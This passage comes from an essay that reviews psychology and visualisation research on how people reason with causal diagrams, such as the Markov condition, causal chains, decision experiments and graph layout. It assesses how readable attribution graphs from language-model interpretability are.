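Someone who violates the Markov condition on an experimenter's graph may be obeying it on a graph of their own. Johnson and Ahn use the example of a smoker with damaged blood vessels. In the experimenter's graph, smoking has separate arrows to blood vessel damage and to poor lung function. But a participant may assume that smoking damages cells and that this damage leads to both problems. The blood vessel damage then suggests that smoking has harmed this person's cells, which makes poor lung function more likely. This inference is correct for the participant's graph. It wouldn't make sense for financial hardship, because smoking leads to hardship through the price of cigarettes rather than through cell damage.

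Park and Sloman (2013), in *Mechanistic beliefs determine adherence to the Markov property in causal reasoning*, compared cases where a cause produces two effects through the same mechanism with cases where the mechanisms differ. In one example, living in Africa leads people to wear sunglasses because of the intense sunlight. Some participants read that people there also wear long sleeves because of the sunlight, and others read that they wear them to protect against malaria. Participants judged how likely one effect was given the cause, and then how likely it was when the cause was present but the other effect was absent. Over several such examples, the average judgement fell from 75.8 to 66.5 when the effects shared a mechanism, but only from 75.1 to 72.0 when they had different ones.

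Shared mechanisms therefore account for much of the error in these examples. They are a less convincing explanation for the errors Rehder found with abstract variables, about which participants had no real-world knowledge. They also don't explain why a single preventive link should almost remove the error. Mayrhofer and Waldmann found in *Agents and Causes* that the size of the error also depends on which variable people see as active. Ambuehl and colleagues know of no theory that most researchers think explains all the findings.

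People who look at a causal graph may reason from a different one, because the names of the nodes alone can suggest causes to them. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to rate how strongly one thing causes another for 56 pairs, such as alcohol consumption and the severity of liver disorders. Without seeing any data, the participants rated some pairs as much more causal than others. In a second study, these prior beliefs affected how much causation people saw in charts.

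### Causal islands and fading effects

People don't always link the causes and effects they know into chains like those in a drawn graph. Johnson and Ahn tested this in an earlier study, *Causal Networks or Causal Islands* (2015). Participants agreed that drinking a glass of wine made Brad fall asleep and that falling asleep made him dream, but denied that the wine made him dream. They did accept that studying led to Carl's perfect score, with learning the material as the step in between. The individual links were equally strong in both kinds of chain.

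Johnson and Ahn explain their result by proposing that people store causal knowledge as separate "islands". Studying and test scores would be on the same island because they belong to one familiar story, but wine and dreams would be on different ones. In other experiments, people who learned two links between variables combined them into a chain. Johnson and Ahn think the two findings are compatible because their study used familiar events. Their participants also had to say whether one event caused another, and some may have thought the wine made a dream more likely but been unwilling to call it the cause.

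People may also expect an effect to weaken as it passes through a system. *Treating symptoms or root causes* (Müller, 2026) reports that the psychologist Peter White found people assume this by default, even for systems where it isn't true.

The assumption is often reasonable when links are uncertain. If smoking raises the probability of airway damage by 0.5, and airway damage raises the probability of cancer by 0.2, then smoking raises the probability of cancer through this chain by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is less than the effect of either link.

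The edges of an attribution graph don't have to behave like this, because they represent amounts of activation rather than probabilities. For example, each unit of activation in one feature might add 2 to the input of a second, and each unit in the second might add 1.5 to the input of a third. As long as the second feature stays active, one extra unit in the first then adds 3 to the third's input, so a reader who expected the effect to fade would be wrong.

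Learning about an intermediate step in a causal chain can make the cause seem weaker, even when the evidence stays the same. *Interpolating causal mechanisms* (Stephan, Tentori and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments in which people received identical data about a cause and an effect. They judged the probability linking the two to be higher when they believed the cause acted directly than when they learned it acted through an intermediate step. This is a mistake because the step was there all along, and the data already reflect it. If 20% of a group of smokers develop cancer, finding out that damaged cilia are part of the reason doesn't change that number. Stephan and colleagues think people confuse discovering an existing mechanism with adding a new variable to the system.

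Learning the mechanism can still make people more willing to believe that a causal link exists. Johnson and Ahn describe a medical study in which duct tape removed warts in 85% of cases, compared with 60% for the usual freezing treatment. They expect many people to doubt this until they hear that the tape irritates the skin, which provokes an immune response that clears the virus. A more detailed graph could therefore convince readers that a cause is real but also lead them to underestimate its strength. In the acronym graph, for example, the word "Digital" might seem to matter less to the output when the figure shows every step between them.

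### Simple and complex explanations

Whether people prefer simple or complex explanations depends on what the explanation tells them. In a 2007 study by Tania Lombrozo, people had to explain two symptoms in a fictional alien. They tended to prefer one disease that caused both symptoms over two diseases that each caused one, unless the pair was much more probable. But in 2017, Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues studied everyday explanations from the internet and found that people preferred the ones with more causes.

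Part of the difference may be that everyday explanations include more detail about how the causes work. Müller cites later research by Zemla and colleagues in which mechanistic detail removed people's dislike of complex causal structures. She also notes that some people like an explanation less as it becomes more detailed.

People can even judge two causes together to be more likely than either one alone, although a combination can never be more probable than one of its parts. In an example from a 1996 study by Ahn and Jeremy Bailenson, Kim has a traffic accident, and the proposed explanation is that she is nearsighted and there was a severe storm. People may find the combination more likely because poor eyesight and poor visibility fit together so well. The effect disappeared when the explanations gave only statistical information, such as that Kim has more accidents than other people. A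 published attribution graph whose boxes form a coherent story may persuade readers in the same way, even if some of the boxes are wrong.

*Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (Pacer, Williams et al., 2013) examined which parts of a causal graph people use to explain an event, comparing people's preferences with four computer models. One of them, Most Probable Explanation, gives the most likely state of every unknown variable. It matched people's choices less well than two models that select a few relevant variables, but the third selective model also did poorly. People therefore don't seem to want an account of the whole graph, though leaving variables out isn't enough to make an explanation good.

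### How large a graph people can reason with

Most of these experiments used three or four variables, and even graphs of that size are hard for people to work out from data. Mark Steyvers and colleagues let participants intervene on three-variable systems and then asked them to pick the right graph from 18. Participants succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing and 100% for an ideal learner. In *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, people classified 82% of the possible links correctly. But when one variable affected another only through a third, they usually added a direct arrow as well. They were right in only 16% of these cases, compared with 33% for guessing.

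These results make it unlikely that people already have accurate graphs of large systems in their heads. They don't show that people would fail to follow a drawn graph, since its readers don't have to discover the arrows themselves.

Following a long path may also take effort. Mary Hegarty showed people diagrams of pulley systems and asked which way one of the pulleys would turn if someone pulled the rope. They took longer when more components lay between the rope and that pulley, which suggests that they worked through the system piece by piece. The small pruned graph for the "International Advanced Security Group" prompt has 55 nodes, far more than the systems in these reasoning experiments had.

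Some psychologists doubt that graphs of any size are the right description of causal thought. Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Causal reasoning with mental models*, propose that people understand causal claims as sets of possibilities. On this view, "the spark caused the fire" means that given the spark, the fire occurs, while "the oxygen enabled the fire" means that given the oxygen, a fire is possible. An ordinary causal graph would use the same kind of arrow for both. Sloman and Lagnado (2015), in *Causality in Thought*, accept causal Bayes nets as the best standard for correct reasoning but argue that they don't fully describe how people think, because people also rely on mechanisms, stories and mental simulation.

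People can still learn to use the notation quickly. In *Inferring Hidden Causal Structure*, Kushnir, Gopnik and colleagues taught participants to draw causal graphs and then showed them events in an unfamiliar system. With minimal training and no feedback, participants used the graphs to represent causes they had not observed.

The premise is therefore largely true of systems with three or four variables, if it means that people understand the direction of arrows and what an intervention would change. It is much less true of missing arrows and long chains. People often add links where there are none, and they may split a long chain into pieces or expect its effect to weaken along the way. A drawing could help with both problems because it shows the whole chain and where arrows are missing, but only if readers rely on it instead of their existing beliefs.

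## Whether causal diagrams improve people's decisions

The second premise is that a diagram lets people use a causal model they didn't already have in mind. In most of the research testing this, participants read about someone with a goal, such as losing weight, and choose which of several actions would best help that person. Some see a causal diagram, some read the same causal information as text, and some see only the question. If the premise is true, the people who see the diagram should make the best choices.

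### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people what Jane should do to avoid gaining weight in her first year of college. She could take a 30-minute walk every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less television. The researchers counted diet as the correct answer because it affects weight most directly.

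Of the people who saw only the question, 88.8% chose diet, compared with 82.7% of those who also read a causal text and 80.1% of those who saw the same information as a small diagram. Walking made up most of the difference, but the share who told Jane to avoid her friends also rose, from 0.9% without causal information to 4.4% with the diagram. The diagram showed avoiding friends as an indirect cause of staying at the same weight, so some participants may have read the arrows correctly and followed them to an answer they would otherwise have dismissed.

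The result was different for diabetes. Participants chose advice for Bob, who has type 2 diabetes and usually meets his friends for hamburgers. The best advice was to order a chicken salad and suggest a bike ride, because this acts on two causes of high blood sugar. Among people without diabetes, 69.9% chose this answer without a diagram and 86.6% with one. Among people with type 2 diabetes, 61.5% chose it without a diagram and 50.0% with one, but only 13 people were in the first group and 10 in the second, so the drop could easily be chance.

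Zheng and colleagues repeated both questions with new participants and also asked them how confident they were. With a diagram, the share who were very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% on the weight question and rose from 41.7% to 68.8% on the diabetes question. Accuracy also fell on the weight question and rose on the diabetes question, so felt and tested understanding agreed here, though they often differ.

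As with the weight question, accuracy on a question about retirement savings fell when people received causal information in either form, from 70.3% to 58.0%. A new question about preventing diabetes provided weaker evidence that diagrams help beginners. People without the disease scored 74.7% with a diagram and 68.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. How much people knew about a subject did not predict whether causal information helped them. People with experience spent as long on the questions as people without it, so they probably weren't ignoring the diagrams.

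The same participants answered three questions about invented systems, so nobody had prior beliefs about them. Everyone received causal information in some form, so the results allow a comparison between diagrams and text, but not between diagrams and no information. With a diagram, 92.0% correctly chose which switches would make a conveyor belt run fastest. For a system in which coloured lights made two robots play more or less music, 81.1% answered correctly with a diagram and 69.4% with text. Text was better for a simple chain, with 78.6% correct against 70.2% for the diagram.

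In the chain, an alien called Vop can put a thought into Ker's mind, and Ker can put it into Ogg's. Each transfer works 90% of the time. Someone who wants Ogg to think of ice cream should plant the thought in Ker, which takes only one transfer. Planting it in Vop takes two, so it works only 81% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the people given the diagram chose Vop, compared with about a sixth of those given the text. Zheng and colleagues suggest that diagrams may be worse than text at making direct causes stand out.

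### Combining a diagram with existing beliefs

*Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) examines why causal information makes some decisions worse. In the study, 337 people each answered four questions about weight, retirement and diabetes and explained their choices in writing. Accuracy was 61.6% without causal information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram, though the difference between text and diagram could be due to chance. On these subjects, the second premise therefore fails both comparisons, because people with a diagram did worse than people without causal information and no better than people with text.

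In their written answers, participants raised many considerations that appeared in neither the diagrams nor the texts, including side effects, their own preferences and how hard each action would be. One called a healthy diet "the hardest thing" to maintain, while another considered it one of the easier options. A third chose exercise because they felt that "we're overmedicating people". Someone who reasons this way can understand every arrow in a diagram and still give an answer that the researchers count as wrong.

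Among people without causal information, those who cited prior knowledge or personal experience were more likely to be correct, but this was not true among people with a diagram. The diagram readers who did best said they had relied only on the information in front of them. Text readers did worse when the text partly matched their beliefs. Kleinberg and colleagues think partial agreement is hard to handle because people have to reconcile two accounts, whereas someone who disagrees completely can ignore the new one.

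This explanation is plausible but tentative. The study was exploratory, and the researchers drew their categories from the participants' answers. They also didn't measure what participants knew beforehand, so the people who relied only on the diagram may have differed from the others in ways that affected their accuracy.

### Diagrams cut to fit the question

Most of the diagrams above could inform several decisions, so readers had to work out which part was relevant to the one they faced. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, removed this step. They started with a diagram of the causes of body weight, simplified from a British government map with over 100 nodes. One group saw the whole diagram with every question. Another saw a small extract for each question, showing only the paths that led to the correct answer. A third group saw no diagram.

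The extract raised accuracy to 84%, compared with 68% for both other groups. On questions about an alien dance contest with the same causal structures, people scored 81% with the extract and 63% with the whole diagram. A second experiment covered 12 everyday topics, such as buying a house and getting people to vote, with full diagrams of 12 nodes each. People given the extract again did best, and those given the full diagram again did no better than those given neither.

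The table shows the percentage of correct answers in all the experiments. A dash means that the experiment didn't include that condition.

| Experiment | No diagram | Full diagram | Full diagram, relevant path highlighted | Extract plus two nodes | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Body weight | 68.3 | 68.1 | – | – | 84.1 |
| 2. Twelve topics | 59.0 | 60.4 | – | – | 72.5 |
| 3a. Body weight | 65.4 | 61.5 | 75.7 | – | – |
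| 3b. Twelve topics | 65.8 | 65.1 | 81.1 | – | – |
| 4. Twelve topics | 54.0 | 58.6 | – | 63.3 | 74.6 |
| 5. Twelve topics, readers choose | 64.6 | 69.7 | – | 77.0 | 80.2 |

In the third pair of experiments, Kleinberg and Marsh kept the full diagram and coloured the relevant path orange. On the 12 topics, accuracy rose from 65% to 81%. On body weight, people with the highlighted path clearly did better than people with the plain diagram, but their lead over people with no diagram could be due to chance. Highlighting made no reliable difference to answers on the alien questions.

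A highlighted diagram contains the same information as a plain one, including anything that might conflict with a reader's beliefs, so Kleinberg and Marsh conclude that the main difficulty is knowing which part of a diagram to use. Their results fit this conclusion, but colouring a path orange also comes close to giving readers the answer. Whoever decided what to colour or cut had to know the best option in advance. None of these experiments compared the diagrams with text, so one sentence naming the relevant cause might have worked just as well.

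The fourth experiment added two nodes and two edges to each extract. Accuracy fell from 75% to 63%, which was no longer reliably better than accuracy without a diagram. The additions should have made the questions easier, because they helped rule out a wrong answer. In one question, for example, Erica is raising money for her cat's dental surgery, and one of her options is to make all donations anonymous. The added nodes showed that public recognition increases donations, which counts against that option.

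Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg (2023), in *Quantifying the Utility of Complexity and Feedback Loops in Causal Models*, found a much gentler decline. They gave 598 people diagrams of six sizes:

| Nodes in the diagram | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 75% | 76% | 73% | 71% | 70% |

Participants in the later study did no worse with five nodes than with two, whereas two extra nodes had lowered performance in the earlier experiment by 11 percentage points. The kind of node may explain the difference. Korshakova and colleagues built their larger diagrams by adding detail and lengthening chains, whereas many of the nodes that Kleinberg and Marsh added concerned one of the other options. Since everyone in the later study had a diagram, it can't show whether the largest diagrams were still better than no diagram.

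In a second experiment, with 797 people, 74% of answers were correct when the diagram had two nodes that affected each other, compared with 69% when it had no such loop. Korshakova and colleagues suggest that loops make people think about the system as a whole. But the loops always included the outcome people were asked about, so they may simply have drawn attention to it.

Researchers who design methods for extracting causal graphs from data have paid little attention to such effects. Korshakova and colleagues reviewed 234 papers on these methods from five major AI conferences between 2000 and 2022. Most scored a method by how accurately it recovered the true graph, and none tested whether anyone could use the result. A method that found more of the true arrows would get a better score even if people made worse decisions with the larger graph.

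### Which cause people choose

Kleinberg and Marsh treated one of their questions about body weight separately because it had two defensible answers. In the question, Daniel is overweight and spends his weekends watching television and cooking. He could add more vegetables to his recipes, which would change his diet directly, or he could fast-forward through the commercials, since seeing food advertisements affects what people eat. The extract showed a chain of three nodes, from advertisements through diet to weight.

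| Choice | No diagram | Full diagram | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables (direct cause) | 96% | 85% | 55% |
| Commercials (distal cause) | 1% | 12% | 44% |

Almost nobody chose the commercials when they saw no diagram, and few did when they saw the full diagram, but nearly half did when they saw only the chain. Highlighting the chain inside the full diagram had a similar but weaker effect, with 33% choosing the commercials.

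Whether this is an improvement depends on the rest of the graph. If the chain is the only route and its links are uncertain, acting on diet is more likely to work, for the same reason that it's better to plant a thought in Ker than in Vop. In a larger graph, a distal cause may affect the outcome by several routes and have more influence overall. Kleinberg and Marsh therefore don't regard either answer as correct.

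They offer two explanations. One is that cutting a diagram can make a node from the middle of a longer chain look like a root cause, meaning one with no causes of its own in the graph, and earlier studies found that people like to intervene on root causes. The other is that a full diagram contains many distant causes that divide people's attention, so they settle for one closer to the outcome.

Whoever chooses where a drawn chain begins also influences what readers want to change. In the published graph for "NDAG", the paths begin at words such as "Digital". If the figure had begun at the features labelled "say D_", some readers might have chosen to intervene there, even though the model would be the same.

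### How much readers want to see

Before each question in the fifth experiment, 800 people chose how much information they wanted. They chose just the basics 42% of the time, the basics plus a little more 23%, no information 21%, and everything 14%. People who chose just the basics were right most often, at 80%, and those who chose no information were right least often, at 65%.

These groups chose their own conditions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the diagrams. People who turned down a diagram may have been worse at the questions anyway. They were also the most confident, and across all participants, more confident people were slightly less accurate (a correlation of −0.15). What readers think they need is therefore a poor guide to how much a diagram should contain, although few made the mistake of asking for everything.

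### Diagnosis and control

Diagrams seem to have been more useful for diagnosis. Müller describes a 2013 study by de Kwaadsteniet, Kim and Yopchick in which practising clinicians and students decided which symptoms would be most informative for diagnosing a mental disorder. Suppose, as an invented example, that a disorder causes insomnia, which causes fatigue, and that it separately causes loss of appetite. A doctor who knows a patient has insomnia learns little from the fatigue, since insomnia would produce it anyway. Loss of appetite is better evidence because it comes from a different causal chain. Both groups relied more on symptoms from different chains with causal diagrams than without them.

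*Causal Information Seeking* also found that people can use causal structure to decide what to observe. Participants who knew a disease's causes and symptoms tended to choose the observation with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce their uncertainty most.

The diagnosis task may have had a better result than the decisions about Jane and Daniel because the graph directly shows the information the task requires. People can follow the arrows to see which symptoms share a chain. To advise Jane, they also have to judge how much a weekend walk is worth, which her diagram didn't show.

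Other researchers have tested diagrams on people who control a simulated system, such as a chemical plant. Participants change the inputs, watch the outputs and try to reach a target. A diagram shows which inputs raise or lower which outputs. According to Müller, diagrams did not help in two of these studies, while Goode and Beckmann found that diagrams helped under particular circumstances. One of the two studies where diagrams did not help, by Putz-Osterloh in 1993, still found that they made people better at applying what they had learned to new problems. So a diagram may teach people something that their performance on the original task doesn't reveal.

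### A task that requires the mechanism

Müller objects that the earlier decision experiments gave causal diagrams too little chance to be useful. The wrong options were mostly implausible, so participants only had to find the node that matched the right one. In one question from Korshakova and colleagues, for example, Jay runs a startup, works more than 60 hours a week and neglects his family. The correct option is to hire more employees and delegate technical tasks. The smallest diagram already has an arrow from "delegation" to effective time management, so extra nodes could only distract participants.

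The objection explains well why people did better with extracts than with full diagrams. It explains less well why they did worse on the weight and retirement questions with causal information than with none. An unnecessary diagram should not have changed their answers, so something else, such as a conflict with what they already believed, must have made their answers worse.

Müller designed a task in which people would need to know how each option works. She chose trimming horses' hooves, which most people know little about but which is simple enough to explain in terms of levers and cracks. For instance, an overgrown wall at the front of a hoof acts as a lever and tears the neighbouring structures apart. Bacteria then infest the cracks and cause an infection called thrush. Disinfecting the cracks treats only the symptom, so the thrush returns within days, whereas shortening the wall removes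 the cause.

After a 12-minute training video, 47 people without experience of hoof trimming worked on five problems. Each problem had six possible interventions:

- one that treated only the symptom
- two that treated a root cause close to the problem
- one that treated an earlier root cause, on a different part of the hoof
- one that had no effect on the problem
- one that made it worse

One of the two nearby treatments had a harmful side effect that participants could not have known about. They rated every intervention from −5 to 5 and then chose the one they thought was best.

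The amount of causal information differed from problem to problem. At the lowest level, participants saw only the intervention's name. The next level added a link showing whether the intervention blocked the problem, worsened it or did neither. The third added one node for the key mechanism, and the fourth showed the whole chain of up to eight steps. At the highest level, participants saw the chain highlighted within a diagram of 18 to 20 nodes. The table shows how many of the 47 people chose each kind of intervention as the best.

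| Intervention chosen | Name only | Link | Key mechanism | Full chain | Chain in large diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom only | 25 | 18 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Nearby root cause (two options) | 15 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Earlier root cause | 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Useless or harmful | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest diagram had the largest effect. Once people could see the link, nobody chose a useless or harmful intervention, and the average rating of the harmful one fell from −1.6 to −4.6. A diagram can help people who know nothing about a system, but a written note that the intervention makes the problem worse might have done the same. Müller didn't include a text condition.

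The more detailed diagrams had a smaller benefit. The number of people who chose the earlier root cause rose from 1 with the link alone to 11 with the large diagram. Without the intermediate steps, it's hard to see why anyone would treat one side of a hoof for a crack in the other. But correspondingly fewer people chose the nearby root causes, and treating the symptom remained the most popular choice at all three of the more detailed levels, even though the diagrams showed that it left the rest of the chain unchanged.

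The ratings of the nearby root causes fell with detail, from 4.0 to 3.5 for the one without a side effect. Müller had expected detail to lower the ratings of the symptom treatment and raise those of the earlier root cause, but neither changed reliably.

She considers several reasons for the appeal of the symptom treatment. Some participants told her they had mainly checked whether a line ended in an arrowhead or a blocker. Others had preferred interventions with a single step, and the symptom treatment always had the shortest chain. We would expect this preference if people assume that effects weaken along a chain. The participants also couldn't be sure that each general mechanism applied to this particular horse. They knew it had thrush, but not whether its hoof wall was too long.

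An attribution graph avoids this last difficulty because it includes only features that were active on the prompt. Readers can therefore tell that each step in the chain occurred, at least in the local replacement model.

The experiment has other limits. Disinfecting an infected hoof is sensible even if it isn't enough, so some participants may have chosen it as a necessary first step. Müller reports the choices without a statistical test, and with 47 people per level, a difference of a few choices could easily be chance. The largest diagram also highlighted the relevant path, so the result is not evidence that people could have found the chain among 20 nodes by themselves. Finding the relevant path was the main difficulty in the experiments by Kleinberg and Marsh.

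### Experts who read about an unfamiliar system

Researchers who open an attribution graph resemble both the people who knew about weight and the people who knew nothing about diabetes. They know a lot about language models and have beliefs about the words in the labels, but they have never seen this particular computation. For example, they may expect "National" to matter more than it does in the "NDAG" graph, and they may be right, because the graph leaves out any influence the word has on attention. A reader who relied only on the graph, as the most accurate diagram readers did in the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, would miss that influence.

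There is little direct evidence about experts. According to Müller, diagrams helped both the clinicians and the students in the 2013 study, but both groups were judging which symptoms to consult rather than what to change. In the last experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the people with type 2 diabetes did much worse with causal information than without, but there were only 19 of them, and living with a disease is not the same as being an expert on it.

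Among the people who asked for an extract in Kleinberg and Marsh's experiment, those with graduate education were right 65% of the time, compared with 78% of those with no more than high school and 79% of those with a bachelor's degree. Kleinberg and Marsh suspect that highly educated people distrust a simple diagram because they think it leaves out important causes. Specialists might well react to a nine-box diagram in the same way, though graduate education in general is a poor proxy for expertise in a subject.

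Müller doubts that experts in hoof care would have favored disinfectant so strongly. She also points out that experts often disagree, and that clinicians draw different causal models of the same disorder. Two specialists with conflicting beliefs could therefore draw different conclusions from the same graph.

Interpretability researchers can test their choices, which none of the participants in the decision experiments could do. Jane's advisers gave one answer and never learned what happened to her weight. A researcher who thinks that suppressing a feature will remove the "A" from an acronym can suppress it and look at the output. So a graph can be useful to researchers even if their first choice is wrong, provided it leads them to a good choice sooner than guessing would, but none of these experiments measured that.

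Most readers of a published attribution graph don't run such checks. The figure they see is much like the extracts, because it shows the paths its authors decided mattered. They will probably reach the authors' conclusion more often than readers of the full graph would. In the experiments, that counted as success because the extracts and orange paths always led to the answer the researchers considered correct. Nobody tested whether participants would notice if the highlighted path was wrong.

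## How size and layout change what readers see

The third premise is that a drawing stays readable at the size needed to account for the model's behaviour. The largest diagram in Müller's experiment had 20 nodes, whereas a pruned attribution graph often has hundreds. Readers of a large graph might be unable to follow the arrows, or might form beliefs based more on the nodes' positions than on the arrows between them.

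### Why a diagram can be easier to use than a text

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) explain how a diagram can be better than a text that contains the same information. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could construct each from the other, and computationally equivalent if the reader can also draw the same conclusions from both with the same ease and speed. A list of arrows and a drawing of those arrows are informationally equivalent, but one may take much more work to use.

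In one of Larkin and Simon's examples, two weights hang from a system of three pulleys, and the problem is to find the ratio of the weights when the system balances. The solution takes seven steps, most of which use the tension in one rope to work out the tension in another. They first wrote the problem as a list of short statements. A simple problem-solver that always searched the list in order would have to check 138 statements in total. When they arranged the same facts by location, as in a diagram, the solver never had more than two neighbouring places to look, and its few false starts failed at once. The physics was the same in both cases, so the whole saving came from less searching.

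Some of the steps depend on something being absent. For example, the tension in a rope equals the weight hanging from it only if no other rope supports that weight. The solver has to check every statement in a list to confirm this, but in a drawing it only has to look at the weight. Likewise, someone with a list of causal arrows has to read all of it to learn whether anything else causes lung cancer, while someone with a drawing can look at the arrows pointing to it.

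A drawing can also let readers see what they would otherwise have to work out. If a text says that a line crosses two parallel lines, the reader has to infer that this creates eight angles, but anyone who draws the lines can see them. Larkin and Simon argue that diagrams of things with no shape, such as supply and demand, have the same advantage. Causal graphs are diagrams of this kind.

Larkin and Simon's numbers come from a model of problem-solving rather than from experiments with people, and a real reader might search a list more cleverly than the model does. The theory is still useful because it predicts when a diagram will fail. A diagram saves no searching if it separates things that readers need to use together. Readers also have to know how to use it. An expert chess player sees an open file, a column of empty squares that a piece could move along, where a beginner sees only separate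 squares. Larkin and Simon think that physics students who "refuse to draw diagrams" may not have learned to draw conclusions from them.

### Crossing lines and arrowheads

Two drawings can present the same graph differently, just as a drawing and a text can. Purchase (1997), in *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?*, made five pairs of drawings of one graph with 16 nodes and 28 edges. The drawings in each pair differed mainly in one property, such as how often the edges crossed.

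For each drawing, 55 computer science students had to find the length of the shortest path between two highlighted nodes. They also had to find the minimum number of nodes, and the minimum number of edges, they could remove to disconnect the two. A researcher who wants to stop a word from influencing a model's output has a similar problem when choosing which features to suppress. The table shows the average number of errors on the three questions.

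| What should make the drawing harder | Errors, easier drawing | Errors, harder drawing | Change in answering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More crossings | 0.29 | 0.80 | +111% |
| More bends in the edges | 0.24 | 0.53 | +21% |
| Less symmetry | 0.29 | 0.31 | +22% |
| Narrower angles between edges | 0.36 | 0.38 | −11% |
| Less alignment to a grid | 0.36 | 0.36 | +7% |

Crossings had by far the largest effect in Purchase's study. Bends also led to more errors, and a lack of symmetry slowed people down, but the other differences could be due to chance. It is less certain that crossings matter more than bends or symmetry in general, because the three can't be measured on a common scale. Her drawing with many crossings may have been a more extreme case than her drawing with many bends.

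Layout programs can often reduce edge crossings by moving nodes. Designers of attribution graphs have less freedom to move them, because they use a node's place on the page to show its token position and layer.

Readers also have to see which way each edge points. In *An Extended Evaluation of the Readability of Tapered, Animated, and Textured Directed-Edge Representations*, Holten, Isenberg and colleagues (2011) consider arrowheads a poor choice for all but very simple graphs, because overlapping heads cause clutter. One alternative they tested is a line that narrows towards one end, which needs no arrowhead. But designers usually use line width to show an edge's strength, and it's hard to show both direction and strength that way at once.

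An attribution graph can avoid this problem if its layers run from the bottom of the page to the top. Every edge goes from an earlier layer to a later one, so a reader who knows this can tell that the lower end of a line is the cause.

### Drawings compared with matrices

An adjacency matrix has no crossings at all. It is a table with one row and one column for each node, and a mark in a cell means that an arrow runs from the row's node to the column's node. For the smoking graph, it looks like this:

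| | Yellowed fingers | Smoking | Airway damage | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellowed fingers | | | | |
| Smoking | ● | | ● | |
| Airway damage | | | | ● |
| Lung cancer | | | | |

When a causal graph is shown as a table, a reader can check for a missing arrow by looking for an empty cell. Following a path takes more work. To get from smoking to lung cancer, the reader has to find the mark under "airway damage" in the smoking row, then go to the "airway damage" row and find the mark under "lung cancer".

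In *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004) compared matrices with node-link diagrams on seven tasks. Their graphs had 20, 50 or 100 nodes, at three densities, and the densest had 3,600 edges. For graphs with more than 20 nodes, matrices were better on most tasks. Node-link diagrams were consistently better only for path-finding, and according to *Evaluating Multivariate Network Visualization Techniques*, this was true whatever the size or density of the graph.

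The division was less clear in studies of larger networks. *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices* (Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, 2018) tested 864 people online, each with one of two real networks. One had 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 edges linking those that often appear in the same recipes, and the other had 332 American airports and 2,126 edges. On questions about connections, people with node-link diagrams were more accurate than people with matrices in five of ten comparisons and less accurate in three. Matrices were better for two of the four tasks about groups of nodes. *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations* (Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues, 2022) found matrices the most reliable format across its tasks.

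Node-link diagrams are therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know how the word "Digital" affects the output "DAG", because the answer is a path. For other questions about a large graph, such as which nodes form a group, a matrix may be better. People find paths more easily in a diagram than in a matrix, but they may still not find them reliably.

### Where path-finding breaks down

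Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, measured how large a graph can get before people can no longer find paths in it. They showed 42 drawings of graphs with 25 to 175 nodes to 22 people with a background in computer science. Participants had to count the nodes on the shortest path between two orange nodes on opposite sides of each drawing, or answer "unsure". The table shows the smallest graphs for which more than half of the answers were wrong or unsure.

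| Edges per node | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

With six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, only about 17% of answers were correct, which is what random guessing would produce.

Participants' ratings of difficulty rose steadily with the number of nodes. The researchers also recorded pupil size and electrical activity in the brain, both of which tend to increase when people think harder. Most of these measures rose with the difficulty of the task up to a point and then fell, even though the researchers had excluded "unsure" answers. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suspect that participants gave up on the hardest graphs. If so, some participants still gave a definite answer after they had stopped trying to find the right one.

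The brain recordings also suggest that people changed their method as the graphs got harder. On easy graphs, the activity resembled that of people finding their way through a space, as if participants were judging routes by eye. On hard graphs, it was more consistent with checking paths step by step and remembering the best one so far. If so, participants were searching the hard graphs much as they would search a list, and had largely lost the advantage Larkin and Simon describe. The recordings were noisy, though, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting them.

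The number of nodes, edges or crossings in the whole graph was a much better predictor of task difficulty than the length or straightness of the shortest path. The number of crossings rose with the number of nodes, so the study can't separate their effects. In an earlier experiment by Colin Ware and colleagues, the properties of the path were the better predictors. Their graphs had 42 nodes and few crossings, and 93% of answers were correct. Yoghourdjian and colleagues think people find the right path quickly in a small graph, so only the path itself matters, but have to examine many wrong paths in a large one. If so, irrelevant nodes would make the answer harder to find, as they seemed to in Kleinberg and Marsh's decision experiments.

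The exact limits would probably differ for other people and other drawings. The study used one type of graph, one layout program and one task, and there is little other evidence to compare it with. Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018) surveyed graph-reading experiments in *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* and found that researchers rarely test the limits of size directly. Most seem to choose graphs they already assume people can read.

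### One network, five arrangements

Layout can affect what readers believe about a graph, even when they can follow every edge. In *The Effect of Spatial Arrangement on Judgments and Errors in Interpreting Graphs*, McGrath, Blythe and Krackhardt (1997) showed each of 80 graduate students three of five arrangements of the same social network, all with the same links. The arrangement influenced how prominent the students thought particular members were, which members they thought connected separate parts of the network, and which they thought belonged together.

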